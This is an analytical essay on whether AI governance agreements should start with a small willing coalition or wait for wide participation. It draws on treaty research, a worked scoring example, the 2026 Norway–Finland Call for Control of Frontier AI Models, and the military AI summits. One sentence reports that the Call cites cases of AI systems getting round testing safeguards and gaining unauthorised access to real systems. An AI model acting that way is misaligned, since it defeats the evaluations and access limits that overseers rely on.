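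The trade-off between wide membership and strict limits depends on every member having the same limit. In Gilligan's own model, one state proposes a list of members with a separate limit for each, and the agreement goes ahead if everyone on the list accepts. A reluctant state can then join with an easy limit without loosening anyone else's, so the trade-off disappears. A wider agreement can even be deeper, presumably because each member gets more in return for its cuts.

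Gilligan's examples include the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. It entered into force in 1989 with 29 states and the European Community, which together accounted for 82% of the world's consumption of the chemicals called CFCs. The treaty did not require all its members to reach the same level. Gilligan accepts that there can be a trade-off between wide participation and strong commitments where members need a single policy, as with the euro.

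The Council of Europe's AI convention also lets parties take on different duties, since each chooses how to deal with private companies. The drafters loosened the rule for every party, not just the reluctant governments, and Norway then volunteered for the stricter option.

Giving countries different duties also suits pollution better than some of the risks from AI. Every tonne of CFCs a country gives up helps a little, wherever the country is. But if one developer releases a model that helps people make biological weapons, careful testing in ten other countries will not undo the damage.

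### Evidence from existing treaties

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, consider the usual trade-off between depth and participation too simple because depth has several parts, which may affect participation differently. They tested this on more than 200 global environmental treaties. Countries were less likely to join treaties with more specific obligations, but monitoring and enforcement did not seem to put them off. Treaties that offered assistance or a way to settle disputes attracted more members.

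Governments may be able to widen an agreement without weakening every part of it. For example, if Kenya hesitated to join a treaty on testing AI models because it had too few engineers, the other members could offer to train more instead of dropping the tests.

The finding on enforcement warrants some caution, for the reason Downs and colleagues gave. Negotiators may include strict monitoring mainly where they already expect governments to accept it, so the data may leave out treaties that would have deterred countries from joining.

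The effect of wider participation may also depend on the stage of cooperation. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that the trade-off affects initial trade agreements among several states, because a large group starts with very different preferences. They expect no such trade-off in follow-up agreements. Most AI agreements are still initial ones, so the trade-off may apply to them.

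### A worked example

Suppose five states do all the world's frontier AI development. The numbers below are invented. A strength of 0 means no commitment, and 10 means strict limits with inspections.

| State | Strongest commitment it would accept | Share of frontier development |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 5% |
| B | 7 | 5% |
| C | 6 | 10% |
| D | 3 | 50% |
| E | 1 | 30% |

If all members take on the same commitment and decide by consensus, the least willing member determines how strong that commitment is. Multiplying strength by coverage gives a rough score for each possible agreement.

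| Members | Strength | Coverage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D and E | 1 | 100% | 100 |
| A, B, C and D | 3 | 70% | 210 |
| A, B and C | 6 | 20% | 120 |

Leaving out E triples the strength and reduces the coverage by less than a third, so the score more than doubles. Leaving out D as well then lowers the score, but the three keenest states still score higher than all five together.

If each state instead took on the strongest commitment it would accept, as Gilligan's model allows, the score would be 40 + 35 + 60 + 150 + 30 = 315, which is higher than the score of any agreement with a common rule.

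The ranking depends heavily on the scale. Multiplying makes a commitment of strength 6 worth twice as much as one of strength 3. If strong commitments were worth disproportionately more, one might square the strength first. The scores would then be 100, 630 and 720, and the smallest group would rank first.

The measure also treats each state's willingness as fixed. If D and E are rivals, D may accept a strength of 3 only if E is bound too. If D would accept no more than 1 without E, the agreement among A, B, C and D would score 70, the worst result of all. This is probably the most serious problem in applying the example to the United States and China, since neither is likely to accept inspections that the other avoids.

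The score also does not reflect whether anyone keeps the agreement or whether it changes anything. If E already does everything that a strength of 1 requires, consensus among all five adds no depth in E. Companies might also move their work from C to E to escape the rules. But a small agreement may look weak at first and then grow as others join.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Norway and Finland made the clearest recent attempt to start with a willing group. In September 2026 the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, asked why governments treated AI companies so gently. He argued that governments would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of their products. Støre was in close contact with other leaders before that month's UN General Assembly, according to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet*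 (2026).

On 21 September Støre and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint statement, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It refers to recent cases in which AI systems got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. AI, the leaders write, "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They make separate demands of companies, governments and UN members:

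- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, by qualified people with enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
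- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution. It would be able to set standards, make verification possible and convene states when AI models crossed certain capability thresholds.

Twenty-two people signed the launch version. One was Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and the other 21 were leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries, including both the president and prime minister of Finland. The countries are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

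Other counts of the statement's endorsers soon appeared. The President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) announced 22 leaders from 20 countries, counting von der Leyen among the leaders. A day later, Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reported 21 countries and the Commission. The statement was open to further endorsements, so another country may have joined overnight.

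The United States, China, France, Japan and the United Kingdom did not endorse the Call at its launch. But its supporters were not all Western allies. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa endorsed it and have also signed the agreement for China's organisation in Shanghai. Governments with quite different partners could evidently agree on a text with specific demands.

Endorsing the Call was easier for these governments because most of its demands fall on someone else. None of the 20 countries is home to Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI or their main Chinese competitors. Norway loses little if an American company has to test its models for longer. The leaders call for "mandatory" testing but do not promise to pass laws requiring it. The Call is specific without being deep, in the sense that Downs and colleagues use, at least for the governments that endorsed it. The European Commission is a partial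 exception, since the AI Act already applies to companies that sell AI in the EU.

The proposed institution is more ambitious because it would revive the idea of capability thresholds from the Seoul summit. But UN members are only to "explore" creating it, and the United States had already opposed even a UN panel with no power to set rules.

Trump responded on 22 September by rejecting any international scheme to govern AI, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026). Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI. He welcomed the leaders' calls that week but wanted every country to go further at home by licensing AI systems, making executives criminally liable for serious harm and barring companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market. He also wanted a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, particularly AI that improves itself.

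### Three declarations compared

The New Delhi declaration of February 2026, the Call and the Paris Declaration of November 2026 all appeared within nine months.

| Text | Endorsers | United States and China | Most specific commitment or demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Delhi declaration | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | Both | Voluntary principles, including wider access to AI resources |
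| Call for Control | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | Neither | Companies should have to test models before release and allow independent evaluation |
| Paris Declaration | 9 governments and 9 companies on the Dutch list | Neither | Developers promise to have ways to shut down models under their control |

The three texts fit the trade-off. The content becomes more specific as the list of governments gets shorter, and the Paris companies made a promise about their own conduct rather than demanding anything of others.

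Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway endorsed both of the smaller groups' texts, the Call and the Paris Declaration. The Élysée version of the Paris text lists the Call among the efforts that had "laid the groundwork" for cooperation. Starting with a small group does not seem to have stopped France, Japan and the United Kingdom from joining a related text seven weeks later.

But the presence of the United States and China may matter more than the number of endorsers, since the longest list is also the only one that includes them both. The G20 ministers' statement on AI, from the same month as the Call, helps to separate these explanations. Eighteen countries, the EU and the African Union were entitled to take part, almost the same number as endorsed the Call, but they included both the United States and China, and the result was a request to preserve national sovereignty.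 So two governments with frontier developers to protect probably weaken a text more than fifty governments that have none.

The 2024 Seoul summit fits the trade-off less well. The ministers' statement had more than twice as many endorsers as the leaders' declaration, but it was more specific about severe risks. Ministers often handle details that leaders leave out, so the extra endorsers may not be why the statement was more specific, but they did not prevent it.

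### The military AI summits

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have produced a second series of texts, none of which is binding. The Netherlands hosted the first summit in The Hague in February 2023, South Korea the second in Seoul in September 2024, and Spain the third in A Coruña in February 2026.

| Text | Endorsing states | United States | China | Most specific content |
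|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, 2023 | Between 50 and a little over 60, depending on the source | Yes | Yes | Invites states to develop national frameworks |
| Blueprint for Action, 2024 | 61 | Yes | No | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons |
| Pathways to Action, 2026 | 35 at the close, later 45 | No | No | Legal reviews, testing requirements and audit trails |

The count for The Hague is uncertain. Dutch foreign minister Hoekstra put it at more than 60 countries in *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM Summit closing event* (2023). *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singapore research institute RSIS, gives more than 50. For Seoul, *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives 61 states out of more than 90 at the ministerial meeting.

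Only 35 of the 85 countries present in A Coruña had endorsed the declaration on military AI by the end of the meeting, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The number reached 40 by late February, and *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists 45, including France, Germany, Japan, Kenya, Pakistan and the United Kingdom. Even with the late additions, this was about half of the countries present, compared with about two-thirds for the Seoul text.

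As support fell, the texts became more practical. The Call to Action (REAIM, 2023) has 25 points, most of which acknowledge, recognise or invite something. One of the firmer points is a promise to work to keep people responsible and accountable for decisions. RSIS (2025) judged the Seoul Blueprint a step up and highlighted its points on nuclear weapons, legal reviews and data management.

The Pathways to Action, from REAIM (2026), is more like a list of tasks for a defence ministry. It asks governments to review the legality of AI-enabled weapons, write testing requirements into procurement, keep audit trails and train staff before they use a system in operations. It encourages each country to appoint someone, such as a chief responsible AI officer, to coordinate the work. It also asks governments to consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis, to prevent an AI error from causing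 unintended escalation. Much of this is still only an invitation, qualified by the phrase "as applicable".

However, a smaller group dropped what was arguably the most important sentence in the REAIM series. REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, the Seoul text, calls it "especially crucial" to maintain human control over actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. The A Coruña text does not mention nuclear weapons, even though it has fewer endorsers and the United States is no longer among them.

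RSIS considers the omission unsurprising because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on how they use their arsenals. All of them either voted against a 2025 UN resolution on AI and nuclear risks or abstained. Three of them, France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom, endorsed the A Coruña text, so the group had shrunk but still included some of the governments most likely to object to that clause.

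It is also doubtful that the stronger text caused the fall in support. Waldersee (2026) reports in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* that tensions between the United States and its European allies made some countries hesitate to sign joint agreements. Those countries may have been reacting to the quarrel over Greenland rather than objecting to provisions such as audit trails. RSIS adds that Spain held the summit later than planned, and that governments seem to have lost momentum in the meantime.

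The Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored UN resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025 to bring some of the summits' ideas to every member state. Far more governments voted for the 2024 resolution than had endorsed the Blueprint. The UN secretary-general then reported on the subject, drawing on governments' contributions, and the 2025 resolution called for three days of informal talks. More governments took part, but the result was mostly further discussion.

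### Why the comparison proves little

Six declarations are too few to establish a general rule. Their subjects include access to computing power, testing before release and legal reviews of weapons, which cannot be ranked on a single scale of strength. The endorsement counts are also hard to compare, because New Delhi's list has had months to grow, while the Call's figure dates from its launch.

A more basic problem is that the same governments chose the guests and shaped the text. India wanted broad support for its summit and produced principles that almost anyone could accept. Norway and Finland wanted tougher language and presumably approached leaders likely to agree. In these cases, the texts with more supporters would be weaker even if no additional government had changed the wording.

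Successive drafts of one text are better evidence, because they can show what changed when a particular government objected. Among the AI agreements, only the Council of Europe convention has a useful public record of its drafts. The wish for more signatures almost certainly weakened its clause on private companies. But Britain, which had a vote, also wanted a weaker clause, so a negotiation without outsiders might also have ended in a compromise.

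### The case for small coalitions

A small group can start now by agreeing on how to test a model or report an accident, then learn what works and offer others procedures that have already been tried. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) says middle powers increasingly recognise that they need to cooperate, and calls for Britain to help. RSIS likewise thinks such countries could sustain the military AI summits without either superpower.

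These governments also control access to their own markets. If the 20 countries behind the Call and the rest of the EU required companies to have a frontier model independently tested before selling it, OpenAI would have to accept the tests or give up its customers in those countries. The rule would apply to an American developer without the US government's consent, though the US might well retaliate.

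Market access has the further advantage of giving outsiders a reason to join, if members reserve it for those who follow the rules. The same is true of test results. Gilligan distinguishes such benefits from those that members cannot keep from outsiders. If American developers hold back a dangerous model, for example, people everywhere are safer, including in countries that promised nothing. Those countries have a reason to stay outside and leave the restraint to others.

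A sales rule would still miss some of the most worrying cases. It would not cover a model that a company uses only internally, and it would be hard to enforce once people could download a model freely.

### The case for waiting for Washington and Beijing

Most of the leading developers of frontier AI are in the United States and China, so a treaty without those two countries would leave out most of what it was meant to control. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) raised this doubt as soon as the Call appeared. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, started with fewer than 30 states but covered most of the problem.

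Waiting could also avoid a text that the missing powers later reject because others wrote it. China already complains about exclusive technology clubs, and if a coalition settled the standards and then invited it to accept them, it would have an easy reason to refuse. Both powers might find it easier to join a modest agreement that they had helped to write, and to strengthen it later. Both did at least endorse the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations.

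Nothing suggests when the wait would end, which is a problem for this argument. China stopped endorsing the military AI texts after 2023, and the United States after 2024. Britain's proposed Manchester Compact will test whether the two countries can accept more than general principles, but the G20 leaders will not meet to consider it until November 2027. Modest agreements also do not reliably grow stronger, as the lost promise on thresholds showed.

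Governments can take different approaches to different rules. Limits on how the most capable models are trained probably need both powers to take part, since each would fear falling behind the other. But a country can set rules on what it buys without anyone else's agreement. Norway, for example, could refuse to use a model in its hospitals until independent evaluators had tested it, though that is much less than the international institution Støre and Stubb have in mind.
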